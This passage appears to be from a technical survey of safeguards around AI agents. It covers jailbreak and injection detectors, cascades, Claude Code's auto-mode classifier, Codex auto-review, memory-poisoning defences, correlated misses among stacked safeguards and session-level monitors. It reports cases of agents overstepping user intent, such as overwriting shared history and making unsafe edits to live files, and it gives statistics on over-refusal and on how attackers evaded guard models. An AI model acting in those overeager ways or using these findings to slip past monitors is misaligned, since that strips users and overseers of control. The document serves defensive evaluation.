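Harmless prompts with suspicious words can push false rejections far above the rate a threshold was set for, as Biswas found with ProtectAI-v2. In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do things its safety training would make it refuse. They set each detector's threshold to reject about 5% of ordinary prompts to Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, and then tried harmless prompts on alarming subjects, such as a shopkeeper asking which shoplifting methods to look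 out for.

When harmless prompts contained alarming words, the false rejection rate rose from 4% to 55% for one detector, SelfDefend, and from 5% to 32% for another, HSF. It rose by 1 to 7 percentage points for three others and fell slightly for two. Training SelfDefend on similar harmless prompts cut its rate to 26% without reducing detection, but the same training lowered another detector's detection rate from 73% to 41%. Alarming words are part of ordinary work at a security company or a hospital, so such organizations should set the threshold using their own traffic.

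### Cascades

A cascade improves the tradeoff between missed attacks and false rejections by running a check that uses little compute on every item, then a more accurate check that uses more compute on the items the first one flags. Suppose 100,000 items include 100 attacks. The first check flags 98 of the attacks and 10% of the legitimate items, so 10,088 items go to the second check. The second check confirms 95% of the attacks and 2% of the legitimate items it receives. The cascade therefore blocks 93 attacks and about 200 legitimate items, for a miss rate of 7% and a false rejection rate of 0.2%.

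The anomaly detector in *MEMSAD* takes less than a millisecond per memory, while a check by GPT-4o-mini takes about 1.2 seconds. The paper proposes using the slower check only for borderline cases. At those speeds, running the LLM on all 100,000 items would take 33 hours of processing, and the cascade would take about 3.4 hours.

In this kind of cascade, the layer blocks an item only if both checks flag it. Unlike a veto, this reduces false rejections but lets misses accumulate. The second check can't catch an attack that the first one passed, so the first threshold should be strict enough to flag nearly every attack. The developer also has to measure the second check on the items that reach it, because the first check has already flagged the legitimate ones among them, and they may well be harder to classify than ordinary traffic.

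### Auto mode in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask the user before running most commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes a moderation layer that replaces most of these requests and checks what the agent reads and does. Like auto mode, *Constitutional Classifiers++* uses a cascade, but auto mode's published error rates for an agent's actions are more detailed.

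On the input side, a probe scans web pages, files and other tool results for injections. When it finds something suspicious, it adds a warning but still passes the text on. A false alarm therefore does little harm, though the article gives no error rates for the probe.

On the output side, auto mode doesn't check read-only actions, such as file searches, or edits to files inside the project. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a two-stage classifier running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The first stage is instructed to lean towards blocking and answers yes or no immediately. If it flags the action, the second stage reasons about the same material before deciding. Neither stage receives the agent's explanations or the tool results, which prevents the agent from arguing for its own action and means that instructions injected into a web page can't reach the classifier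 directly.

Anthropic measured each stage on employees' ordinary tool calls, on real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and on static, computer-generated attempts to leak data.

| | Legitimate actions blocked (10,000 calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

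The second stage removed about 95% of the false alarms, but it also released about 11% of the overeager actions the first stage had flagged. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for overeager actions could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, it treated a request to "clean up" some code as permission to overwrite the shared history.

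At a false-block rate of 0.4% per action, about 18% of 50-action tasks would have at least one false block. Auto mode limits the disruption from each block by telling the agent the reason and letting it look for a safer route. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode stops and asks the user.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher error rates from an independent test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 received 128 deliberately ambiguous maintenance tasks, such as cancelling "my stale job" when a colleague had a similar one, with no attacker involved. Of the 160 actions that reached the classifier, it missed 70% of the unsafe ones and blocked 32% of the safe ones. Ji and colleagues warn against comparing these rates directly with Anthropic's, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. Users might see results anywhere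 between those of the two tests, from very few false blocks in routine work to many errors of both kinds when instructions are vague.

Anthropic later strengthened the classifier with help from the safety company Apollo Research, which inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across the attacks Apollo had shared and a second set it had withheld. In a separate test by Trajectory Labs in July 2026, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 with auto mode on. However, the attacks were developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and their average success rate against the newer models was only 0.09% even without auto mode, so the result is weak evidence of what the moderation layer added.

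OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar system. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 actions inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within a sandbox and needed no review. A reviewer running on GPT-5.4 Thinking approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After the denials, the agent found a safer alternative in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. Even if all seven denials were mistakes, the false rejection rate over all actions would be 0.07%. On static synthetic tests, the reviewer missed 9.7% of overeager actions and 0.7% of prompt injections aimed at running code or leaking data.

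### Sending the middle band to a person

The cost rule also shows which items a person should review. If a review costs c_review and the reviewer is always right, reviewing an item is cheaper than passing it when p > c_review ÷ c_miss, and cheaper than blocking it when p < 1 − c_review ÷ c_reject. At 50 cents per review, the shop should pass emails with a risk below 0.25%, block those above 75% and send the rest to an employee.

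Real reviewers make mistakes, especially after many routine approvals. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. It also hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them that it was measuring their approvals, and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Motwani's simulated user was far more careful, approving one in ten false values.

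If a reviewer catches only 13.6% of attacks, review beats passing an email only when the risk is above 1.8%, and beats blocking it only when the risk is below 0.9%. No email meets both conditions, so the middle band disappears and the shop should either pass or block each email.

The testers weren't working on their own code, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that its classifier does better than people. A trained reviewer who sees a few items a day, each with an explanation, might do much better than the testers did. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests, which suggests they pay more attention to fewer, larger questions. The width of the middle band should depend on how many attacks its reviewers catch. A developer can measure this by occasionally inserting harmless test cases.

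### Stricter thresholds for more harmful actions

Since c_miss depends on what an action can do, using one threshold for every action is rarely the cheapest policy. If a false rejection costs the shop $2, the shop should block a $2,000 refund when the risk exceeds 0.1%. If a misfiled note costs $2 to correct, the shop should block the filing only when the risk exceeds 50%.

OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* states the same principle, that everyday low-risk actions should run freely and higher-risk actions should stop for review. In 2026, Anthropic added "hard denies" to auto mode, a category of actions the classifier should never approve, such as sending code or secrets to outside parties. A user who still wants to take one of these actions has to run the command personally or leave auto mode.

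Extra strictness increases false rejections. In Ji and colleagues' test, auto mode's false rejection rate rose from 9% on low-impact targets to 35% on high-impact ones, such as production systems, while its miss rate fell only from 88% to 75%. These figures include actions that auto mode never checks.

Those unchecked actions show that an action's type can be a poor guide to its harm. Auto mode exempts edits to project files because a programmer can normally undo them. But in Ji and colleagues' test environment, some project files controlled live jobs and stored data. When the usual command was missing, the agent edited those files directly. Of 93 such edits, 51 were unsafe, and all of them went through.

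### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration lets a developer guarantee a particular false rejection rate without assuming that the score is an accurate probability, because it uses only the order of the scores. For a 5% rate, the developer takes 99 legitimate items that were not used to train the detector and sets the threshold at the fifth-highest risk score among them. If the next legitimate item comes from the same population, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it lands in the top five, so the chance of a false rejection is 5%.

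The method assumes that the new item and the calibration items are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. This assumption fails if users start submitting a new kind of document or if an update changes the detector's scores. The 5% is an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn, so an unlucky set can give a higher rate. Because the method uses only legitimate items, it does not guarantee a limit on missed attacks.

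*MemShield* (Deshmukh, Das and Kiran, 2026) uses a conformal threshold to screen the memories that an agent retrieves for a question. It is designed to detect coordinated poisoning, in which at least two of the four retrieved memories come from an attacker. The first tier ignores the memories' content and uses logistic regression to combine three signals: whether they were written close together in time, share authors and carry the same context label. It flags the batch if the combined score is higher than for 95% of clean batches. Otherwise, an LLM judge estimates the probability that each memory is malicious, and the second tier flags the batch if the highest of the four probabilities exceeds the conformal threshold.

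For the second tier, the chance of flagging a clean batch is at most

α + 1 ÷ (N + 1),

where α is the error rate the developer chooses and N is the number of clean calibration batches. With α = 0.05 and N = 30, the bound is 8.2%. With 200 batches it would be 5.5%.

In tests with four open models from 2024, the whole defence flagged 9.6% of clean batches on average, and more than 10% in 23 of 48 combinations of model, search method and dataset. Chance explains some of the results above 10%, since each combination had only 30 clean batches and four false flags were enough to exceed that rate. But the bound also covers only the second tier, and the first tier adds its own false rejections. With Mistral-7B, the judge rated so many clean memories as almost certainly malicious that the conformal threshold rose to 1.0. The second tier could then flag nothing, so on its own it would have met the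 guarantee while catching no attacks. The first tier still flagged 6.4% of clean batches.

The full defence caught 99% of static attacks, the same as the first tier alone. It caught 73% of attacks when adaptive attackers varied their memories' authors, and 47% when they disguised all three signals.

Deshmukh and colleagues report 67.8% fewer calls to the judge than checking every memory would have required. That saving depends on the test material, in which 60 of every 90 batches were poisoned. Only batches flagged by the first tier skipped the judge, so a clean batch had to go through it to pass. If attacks were as rare as one in 10,000, nearly every retrieval would need four calls to the judge, and most of the saving would disappear.

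## Do the checks fail independently?

Three checks that each miss 20% of attacks would together miss only 0.8% if their misses were independent. To find out how far a real pair of checks departs from such an estimate, a developer needs one more number, the correlation between their misses. If two checks miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the same attacks, the share that gets past both is exactly

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

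where ρ is the correlation. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the checks miss exactly the same attacks.

If each check misses 10% of attacks, the square root is 0.09. Both checks then miss 1% of attacks at a correlation of ρ = 0, 5.5% at ρ = 0.5 and 10% at ρ = 1. At ρ = 0.5, the second check still nearly halves the miss rate, but more than five times as many attacks get through as would if the checks failed independently. At a correlation of about −0.11, each check would catch everything the other missed, so no attacks would get through.

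These figures apply to a veto, where any one check can block an input or output. A weighted score can do worse because it may pass an attack that one check caught or count correlated evidence twice.

### Why separately built checks miss the same attacks

Two detectors that share no code can still fail together, because some attacks are harder to detect than others. *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) makes this point about intrusion detectors, programs that look for hostile activity on a computer network. It draws on research into having separate teams write versions of the same program, in the hope that the versions won't all fail at once. In experiments, the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict, but using several was still much more reliable on average than using one.

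Suppose 10% of attacks are hard to detect, and two detectors each miss 91% of the hard attacks and 1% of the rest. Each detector then misses 10% of attacks overall. Even if their misses are independent within each group, 8.3% of all attacks get past both detectors, not the 1% you would get by multiplying the overall rates. An attacker who learns which attacks are hard can send only those, and 83% of them will get past both.

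Littlewood and Strigini consider claims of independence "rarely (if ever) correct" and describe several ways to reduce the overlap in what detectors miss. Keeping the detectors apart, for example on separate machines, stops a fault in one from affecting the other, but at best it makes their failures independent. Building them on different methods can lower the correlation further. The most demanding approach, which they call "tailored diversity", is to choose each detector for its strength against the attacks that the other tends to miss. This can make joint misses rarer than they would be if the detectors failed independently.

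### Seven safeguards around one chat model

Alotaibi and Ahmed, in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested the assumption on language models in August 2026. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023 that is fairly easy to manipulate into giving harmful answers. Using knowledge of the defence, an automated search tried to elicit 100 harmful behaviours, such as instructions for a crime. It recombined sentences placed around each request and kept the versions that worked best. An attack counted as a success only if it got past the safeguards and the model gave a harmful answer.

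| Safeguard | How it works | Attack success | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74% | 8% |
| Likelihood filter | Blocks improbable text | 72% | 8% |
| Anomaly statistic | Looks for unusual tokens without using a model | 74% | 8% |
| Early-layer probe | Reads activations near the model's input | 75% | 15% |
| Middle-layer probe | Reads activations halfway through the model | 73% | 26% |
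| Refusal prompt | Adds a standing instruction that encourages refusals | 75% | 39% |
| Altered copies | Changes characters in four copies of the prompt and follows the majority response | 65% | 20% |
| Guard model | Labels prompts and answers as safe or unsafe | 3% | 26% |

The guard model made a large difference, the altered copies helped a little, and the other five safeguards had no detectable effect on this attacker. Most of the thresholds blocked only about 1% of ordinary instructions, but some safeguards refused many of the 100 harmless prompts because these were on similar subjects to the harmful ones.

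Alotaibi and Ahmed then asked three questions that people often treat as one:

1. If an attacker adapts to each safeguard separately, can the attacker obtain the same harmful behaviours past both?
2. If two safeguards receive the same prompt, do they both fail?
3. How often does an attack on the assembled stack succeed?

The formula for joint misses applies when the checks judge the same prompt, so only an experiment on the second question can measure the correlation it needs. The third question matters most to someone deploying a system, and answering the first two doesn't settle it. For example, the guard model may catch a prompt that was rewritten to beat the likelihood filter.

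### Attacking each safeguard separately

The search is partly random, so Alotaibi and Ahmed ran it three times against the model with no safeguards. The runs tended to succeed on the same behaviours, with an average correlation of 0.62, because Vicuna-7B agrees to some harmful requests more readily than others. Separate attacks on two safeguards that did nothing would therefore also have a correlation of about 0.62.

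The correlations for the 15 pairs without the guard model ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Five exceeded the baseline of 0.62, the highest by only 0.026. An excess that small could easily be chance, since the three comparisons between undefended runs ranged from 0.56 to 0.66. There is therefore no clear evidence that any pair of safeguards fails together more than two undefended runs of the same attack do. One author also labelled some of the answers by hand. With those labels in place of the automatic ones, none of the 15 pairs exceeded the baseline.

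This result doesn't prove that the safeguards fail independently, because independent failures would have a correlation near 0 and these correlations were far higher. For example, attacks beat the middle-layer probe on 73% of behaviours and the early-layer probe on 75%. If those failures were independent, both probes would fail on 55% of behaviours, but both failed on 67%. The experiment can't show that this overlap comes from a weakness the two probes share, because differences in how hard each behaviour was to obtain explained 71% or 83% of the correlation, depending on the calculation method. The estimates were also imprecise, with a typical 95% confidence interval 0.34 wide, so a moderate shared weakness could have gone unnoticed.

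The pairs that included the guard model had correlations of only 0.01 to 0.11, but low correlations don't show that checks fail independently when their miss rates are very different. If one check misses 3% of attacks and another misses 72%, the correlation can't exceed about 0.11, even if every attack that gets past the first also gets past the second. The guard model and the likelihood filter had a correlation of 0.11, so nearly every behaviour that got past the guard model also got past the filter.

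### Sending the same prompt to every safeguard

For the second question, Alotaibi and Ahmed collected the 800 final prompts from all the searches in one run and sent each to every safeguard. The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe blocked none of them, so both passed on whatever the undefended model answered. This explains their correlation of 1.0, which would normally suggest a shared blind spot. The anomaly statistic blocked 7 prompts, the middle-layer probe 30, and the guard model 786.

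A developer could easily mistake inactive checks for correlated ones. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend including the undefended model in the comparison, because a check whose results match that model's almost perfectly does nothing useful against the attacks tested. On Vicuna-7B, four of the seven checks matched it this closely.

In a repeat of the test on Llama-2-7B, which refuses more readily, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of 800 prompts. Its results still had a correlation of 0.97 with those of the undefended model, because nearly all the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway. The anomaly statistic blocked only 295 prompts, but it was the better check because many of those would have succeeded.

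### Attacking the assembled stack

For the third question, the attacker searched for ways past a stack of several safeguards, any one of which could veto. The table compares the result with a prediction based on the attacks against each safeguard alone. The prediction counts a behaviour as obtainable only if the attacker had obtained it past every safeguard in the stack in those separate attacks.

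| Stack | Predicted attack success | Measured attack success | Best single safeguard in the stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Six, without the guard model | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| Both probes | 67% | 75% | 73% |
| Middle-layer probe and refusal prompt | 67% | 76% | 73% |
| Likelihood filter and anomaly statistic | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Anomaly statistic and altered copies | 59% | 66% | 65% |

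The prediction was too optimistic for every combination except the full stack, where the figures are too low to compare. None of the four pairs did better than its stronger member alone. The six-safeguard stack beat its best member by about 7 percentage points, but the predicted gain was 17.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between prediction and measurement to interactions between the safeguards. Chance in the search may also explain much of it. Two runs against the undefended model each succeeded on about 74% of behaviours, and with a correlation of 0.62, the formula predicts that both succeeded on 67%. The same method would therefore predict a drop in attack success from 74% to 67% even with no safeguards in place. Either way, a developer shouldn't estimate a stack's strength by combining results from separate attacks.

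The interactions between the safeguards are clearer for harmless prompts, because no random search was involved. When the seven safeguards were tested one at a time, at least one of them refused 60 of the 100 harmless prompts. The assembled stack refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused alone. The refusal prompt and the altered copies both change what the model generates, and together they caused refusals that neither caused separately. The stack also refused 398 of another 400 harmless prompts, which were chosen because models often refuse them unnecessarily.

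The guard model alone allowed 3% of attacks to succeed and refused 26% of the matched harmless prompts. Adding the other six safeguards reduced attack success to 2%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance, but more than tripled refusals of the harmless prompts. In this test, the guard model clearly worked better alone.

### What a different attacker changed

A second attacker, a language model that read each reply and rewrote its request, got past the guard model 19% of the time, compared with 3% for the first attacker. It tried only about a thirtieth as many prompts. Alotaibi and Ahmed explain that the guard model recognised the first attacker's recombined sentences as attempted manipulation, whereas the second attacker made the request itself look harmless.

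The second attacker succeeded only 22% of the time with no safeguards, so the guard model reduced its success rate only slightly, to 19%. The comparison is slightly biased against the guard model, because each search against a safeguard started from the prompts that the undefended search had found, which gave it more attempts. With this attacker, too, the results did not show that any pair of safeguards failed together more than repeated runs of the attack.

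Llama-2-7B was a less informative comparison because attacks on it rarely worked. With no safeguards, the first attacker succeeded 15% of the time, and the correlations between repeated runs varied from 0.17 to 0.50. The six-safeguard stack again did worse than predicted, allowing 6.3% of attacks instead of 1.3%. Its best single safeguard, the refusal prompt, allowed 5.3% on its own. The full stack stopped all 300 attacks, but it also refused all 500 harmless prompts.

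These percentages shouldn't be applied to a moderation layer around a current agent. Both models are small and date from 2023, and the attackers wanted harmful answers in a single chat exchange. Nobody tested prompt injection, tool calls or memory. The stack also used a veto, so the experiment doesn't show how the same signals would perform in a weighted score. The methods carry over better than the percentages, particularly comparing pairs with an undefended baseline and attacking the assembled system.

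### Rules and judges on agents' actions

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) provides newer evidence about agents. It examined checks on actions that an agent proposes, such as running a command. The test included 560 static actions that should be blocked, and a set of 174 pattern rules and several LLM judges assessed each one. The table counts an attack as missed if a check would have let it run.

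| Pair of checks | Miss rate of each | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and Claude Opus 5 | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Rules and Claude Sonnet 5 | 13.4% and 17.0% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 5 | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.5% and 17.0% | 1.8% | 8.8% |

The number of attacks that both checks missed was close to the estimate for independent failures when rules were paired with a judge, but almost five times that estimate for two judges. The Opus results combine two versions because the provider answered nearly half of the batches with Claude Opus 4.8 instead of Opus 5, but the pattern was similar for both.

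Judges from different companies still tended to miss the same cases. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's misses had correlations of 0.27 to 0.44 with those of GPT-5.5 and the three Claude judges, but only 0.06 with those of the rules. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) had found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer.

A judge from another company can still be worth adding. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) tested models that look for errors in documents and code. Two reviews by the same model found 64 of 150 known errors, while reviews by two different models found 85. Independent reviews with the same individual success rates would have found about 96. *Send a SCOUT First* (2026) found that prompt injection detectors also made different errors, but their misses were concentrated in one category of well-hidden attacks.

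Yang cautions that the rules' independence remains unproven. The confidence intervals were too wide to rule out a moderate correlation. Yang also created the rule engine, and the test actions came from the same project. On 558 risky commands collected by another team, each check missed most of the attacks, and the overlap between rules and judges was about halfway between what independent checks would show and complete overlap.

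A check can fail independently of the others and still be too weak to help. The rules missed 53% of 87 attacks involving cloud services, which they weren't written for. Yang then added rules for cloud services, which lowered the rules' overall miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% (counting actions held for review as missed). But the new rules caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed, so they added nothing to a stack with three judges.

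### How much extra signals add to an average or a vote

Correlation affects averages and votes differently from vetoes. Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003), in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, describe an earlier result by Tumer and Ghosh for classifiers whose probability estimates are averaged. If L classifiers are equally accurate and the average correlation between their errors is δ, the share of one classifier's avoidable error that remains after averaging is

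(1 + δ(L − 1)) ÷ L.

With four classifiers, 25% of the avoidable error remains if δ is 0, 55% if δ is 0.4 and all of it if δ is 1. The derivation also assumes things about the errors that aren't fully true of real classifiers, so these figures are only a guide.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) uses the reciprocal of the same expression to calculate how many independent votes a panel is equivalent to. Nine LLMs from seven model families judged whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the panel was equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 0.39 × 8), or about 2.2 independent votes. Its majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. The task was unrelated to security, but the result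 is a reason to doubt that a fifth or sixth LLM judge would add much to a trust score.

Choosing the set of signals with the lowest average correlation may not give the best combined score. Kuncheva and Whitaker used ten measures of diversity to test whether more diverse teams of classifiers gain more from being combined. In simulated teams whose members were equally accurate and equally correlated with one another, more diverse teams gained more from majority voting, and negatively correlated classifiers gained more than independent ones. The relationship was much weaker for 14,700 teams of three classifiers trained on real breast cancer data, where the correlation between diversity and the gain over the best single classifier was at most 0.38.

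One reason is that an average correlation can hide large differences between pairs of classifiers. In one of the paper's examples, three classifiers were each right 60% of the time and had a slightly negative average correlation. Their majority vote was right only 57% of the time, because two of the three were too often wrong at once. The gains on real data were also small, which made them hard to predict. A developer can use correlations to find redundant signals, but has to test the combined score to learn how well it works.

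### What to measure before calling signals orthogonal

Sunil and colleagues describe the signals in their memory defence as "orthogonal", meaning that each adds separate information. But the 54 poisoned records in the Gemini 2.0 Flash run received perfect scores, which suggests that the checks all missed the same attacks. The same model judged both the code's safety and its relevance, so one persuasive excuse in the text could have influenced both.

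A designer can test whether the checks fail independently by running every check on the same attacks and recording all the results, even when an early check has already blocked the item. Ordinary logs from a cascade aren't enough, because the later checks never run on items the first one passed. The designer should also run the attacks on the agent without any checks, to find out which ones would have worked, and should treat one detector used at several checkpoints as a single source of evidence until the results show otherwise.

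The results need to be separated by type of attack, as Littlewood and Strigini recommend. Suppose half of the attacks are injected instructions and half are false payment details. A guard model misses 5% of the instructions and 60% of the false details, while a second check that looks up account numbers misses 50% and 4%. Multiplying the overall miss rates, 32.5% and 27%, gives an estimate that both checks miss 8.8% of attacks. But at most 5% of the instructions and 4% of the false details can get past both checks, however strongly the checks' misses are correlated within each type. If either check can veto, at most 4.5% of all attacks get through, or at most 5% if the attacker sends only one type. These limits hold only while the attacks resemble those in the test.

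Joint misses are rare, so the test has to be large. The rules and Claude Opus 5 had seven joint misses in 560 actions, which is compatible with a true rate of about 0.5% to 2.6%. The designer should also decide in advance whether an item held for human review counts as caught. In Yang's test, GPT-5.5 missed 1.4% of attacks when held items counted as caught and 9.8% when they didn't, and the choice reversed five of the study's conclusions.

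For a composite trust score, the most direct test is to remove one signal, reset the threshold to give the same false rejection rate, and count how many more attacks get through. If hardly any more do, the signal is redundant or ineffective, regardless of how it correlates with the others. The designer should then attack the complete system several times with at least two kinds of adaptive attacker, and run ordinary work through it to count the false rejections.

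## Does scoring the whole session catch what single checks miss?

An attacker can split a task into steps that each look harmless. In an example from *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026), an agent lists some files, reads a configuration file, summarises the credentials in it, and sends a "report" to an outside address, all over four sessions. Each request resembles ordinary office work, and the theft is visible only in the full sequence. *STAC* (2025) collected 483 cases in which tool calls look harmless individually but cause harm together.

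*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 campaign against thirty targets in which attackers gave Claude Code small tasks that looked like defensive security work. Anthropic recognised the campaign by piecing together evidence from separate sessions. A moderation layer that scores each item alone can't combine evidence, so some systems keep a score for the whole session, and a suspicious step still counts when later steps are scored.

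### Why averaging the steps doesn't work

The obvious session score is an average of the scores for each message, but an average doesn't grow with repetition. Corll (2026), in *Peak + Accumulation*, studied a filter that uses pattern rules to give each message a risk from 0 to 1 and blocks at 0.7. If every message scores 0.5, the average is 0.5 after one message and still 0.5 after twenty. Corll's alternative is

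session risk = highest message risk + 0.45 × share of messages that match a pattern + bonuses,

with bonuses for matching several kinds of pattern, for steadily rising scores and for near-repetitions. Four messages that each score 0.5 now give 0.95, while one such message among four gives 0.61.

The formula caught 90.8% of 588 static attack conversations that Corll assembled from published attack phrases, and flagged 1.2% of 10,066 harmless ones. It caught no attacks in two other collections, where the attacker worked gradually towards the goal in innocent language. Adding up suspicion across a session helps only if individual steps look at least slightly suspicious. Otherwise, a check has to consider the content of several steps together.

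### A trust agent that keeps notes

*Adversarial Intent is a Latent Variable* (Singh, Pahuja and colleagues, 2026) presents a Fujitsu system that tries to do both. The paper treats malicious intent as something the moderation layer can't observe and has to infer from a series of clues. In theory, the layer would infer it with Bayes' theorem, using the odds of an attack after one checkpoint as the prior odds at the next.

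Suppose the odds that a session is an attack start at 1 to 1,000, and the result at each of five checkpoints is four times as likely for an attack as for a legitimate task. One such result raises the risk to only about 0.4%. If the results are independent, all five multiply the odds by 4⁵, or 1,024, and raise the risk to about 51%. A layer that keeps no record between checkpoints would calculate a risk of about 0.4% each time.

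The exact calculation is impractical because it would need a probability for every possible document, tool result and attack plan. The Fujitsu system instead has an LLM keep a short written assessment. This "trust agent" runs separately from the main agent and inspects the user's question, the choice of tool, the retrieved documents, the tool results and the final answer. At each of these checkpoints, it receives the new item and the current assessment, approves, cleans or refuses the item, and updates the assessment. Because the assessment has a fixed format, the computation grows in proportion to the number of checkpoints. It would grow with the square of that number if the agent reread the full log each time.

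The assessment starts empty for each new question, so it links the steps of one task but doesn't carry evidence of suspicious behavior from one request to the next. Detecting the four-session theft would require that.

Singh and colleagues also argue that repeating a detector without memory may add nothing. If a poisoned document appears in the search results and again in the answer, a detector that reacts to both in the same way will catch both or neither, so the correlation in the joint-miss formula is 1. A detector with memory can react differently the second time because its assessment has changed.

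### What the trust agent stopped

The tests used 43,774 static attacks on an agent running on GPT-4o, with GPT-4o as the trust agent too.

| Attack | Success without the trust agent | Success with it | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in retrieved text | 76.5% | 15.7% | 4.87-fold |
| Text in images, read by character recognition | 22.3% | 2.0% | 11.15-fold |
| Text in images, read directly by the model | 10.1% | 5.5% | 1.84-fold |
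| Harmful questions from the user | 59.0% | 4.1% | 14.39-fold |
| Switching the agent to another tool | 82.1% | 63.5% | 1.29-fold |
| Gradual manipulation over several turns | 48.5% | 8.9% | 5.45-fold |

The headline 6.5-fold reduction in attack success is an average that gives each row equal weight, even though tool-switching attacks made up a third of the test. When every attack is weighted equally, the success rate fell from about 66% to about 27%, a roughly 2.4-fold reduction.

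Tool switching leads the agent to choose a plausible but wrong tool. Singh and colleagues say the result is poor because the attack and a legitimate task can produce the same text at every checkpoint. In those cases, remembering earlier checkpoints doesn't help, because none of them distinguishes the attack from the task. They recommend fixed controls, such as a list of permitted tools and checks on the values passed to those tools.

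One experiment measured what memory contributed by running the trust agent with and without it against attacks that placed instructions in retrieved text. Without any trust agent, these attacks succeeded 76.5% of the time.

| | Final answer checked only | All five checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Without memory | 56.7% (inferred) | 56.7% |
| With memory | 43.9% | 30.3% |

Removing the memory from the full system raised attack success by 26.4 percentage points, and checking only the final answer raised it by 13.6. These differences suggest that both the memory and the extra checkpoints matter, but the size of their effects is uncertain. The full system allowed 30.3% of attacks in this test and 15.7% in the main test of the same kind of attack. The paper doesn't explain this 14.6-point gap, which is larger than the effect of the extra checkpoints.

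The figure marked "inferred" comes from the theoretical argument, and nobody ran that version, so the experiment doesn't test the claim that extra checkpoints without memory add nothing. The comparison also used attacks that place instructions in a document, which one good check might be enough to catch. The gradual attacks would have been a better test of memory, but the paper gives no comparison for them.

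### Who attacked the trust agent?

The evaluation didn't include attacks aimed at the trust agent. The threat model assumes an attacker who can't see the trust agent, and the attacks came from an automated process that had tested them on an unprotected system. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that someone who knew the trust agent's instructions might craft text to get past it or inject instructions into it.

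Such an attacker could also exploit the written assessment. The trust agent writes it after reading untrusted text and rereads it at the next checkpoint, so a misleading sentence that gets into it could affect every later decision. *AgentWatcher* (2026), by contrast, tested its monitor against text written to influence both the monitor and the agent.

For most attacks, GPT-4o also judged whether the attack had succeeded. If it fails to recognise some kind of harm, it may approve a harmful answer as the trust agent and then, as the judge, count the attack as a failure, making the defence look better than it is. People checked 750 of the judge's decisions and agreed with more than 95% of them, so the results are probably not badly wrong. Agreement was lowest, at 85%, for harmful questions from the user, the category with the largest reduction. Tool switching, where the improvement was smallest,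 used a formal rule instead of GPT-4o.

The trust agent more than tripled the average response time on 100 ordinary questions, from 2.6 to 8.6 seconds, mainly because the checkpoints run one after another. Ratings of answer relevance stayed at 0.93 on 3,610 factual questions. However, the paper gives no false rejection rate, and these questions seldom resemble attacks.

### Three signals for a whole conversation

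In *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026) calculate a numerical score for conversations. It combines three signals:

- Topic drift measures how far the meaning of the conversation has moved from the user's opening request.
- Accumulated information tracks what the model has disclosed about each person, organisation or place. Sensitive facts carry more weight, and the signal squares the share of a profile that is complete, so half a profile counts as 0.25 and a full one as 1.
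- Rising compliance measures whether refusals have become less common over the last six turns.

The session's risk is the highest value the weighted sum reaches. The weights, 0.35, 0.45 and 0.20, were set by hand. Mishra and colleagues tested this method on synthetic conversations with eight user messages each. Half of the conversations were attacks, and half were harmless but on matching topics.

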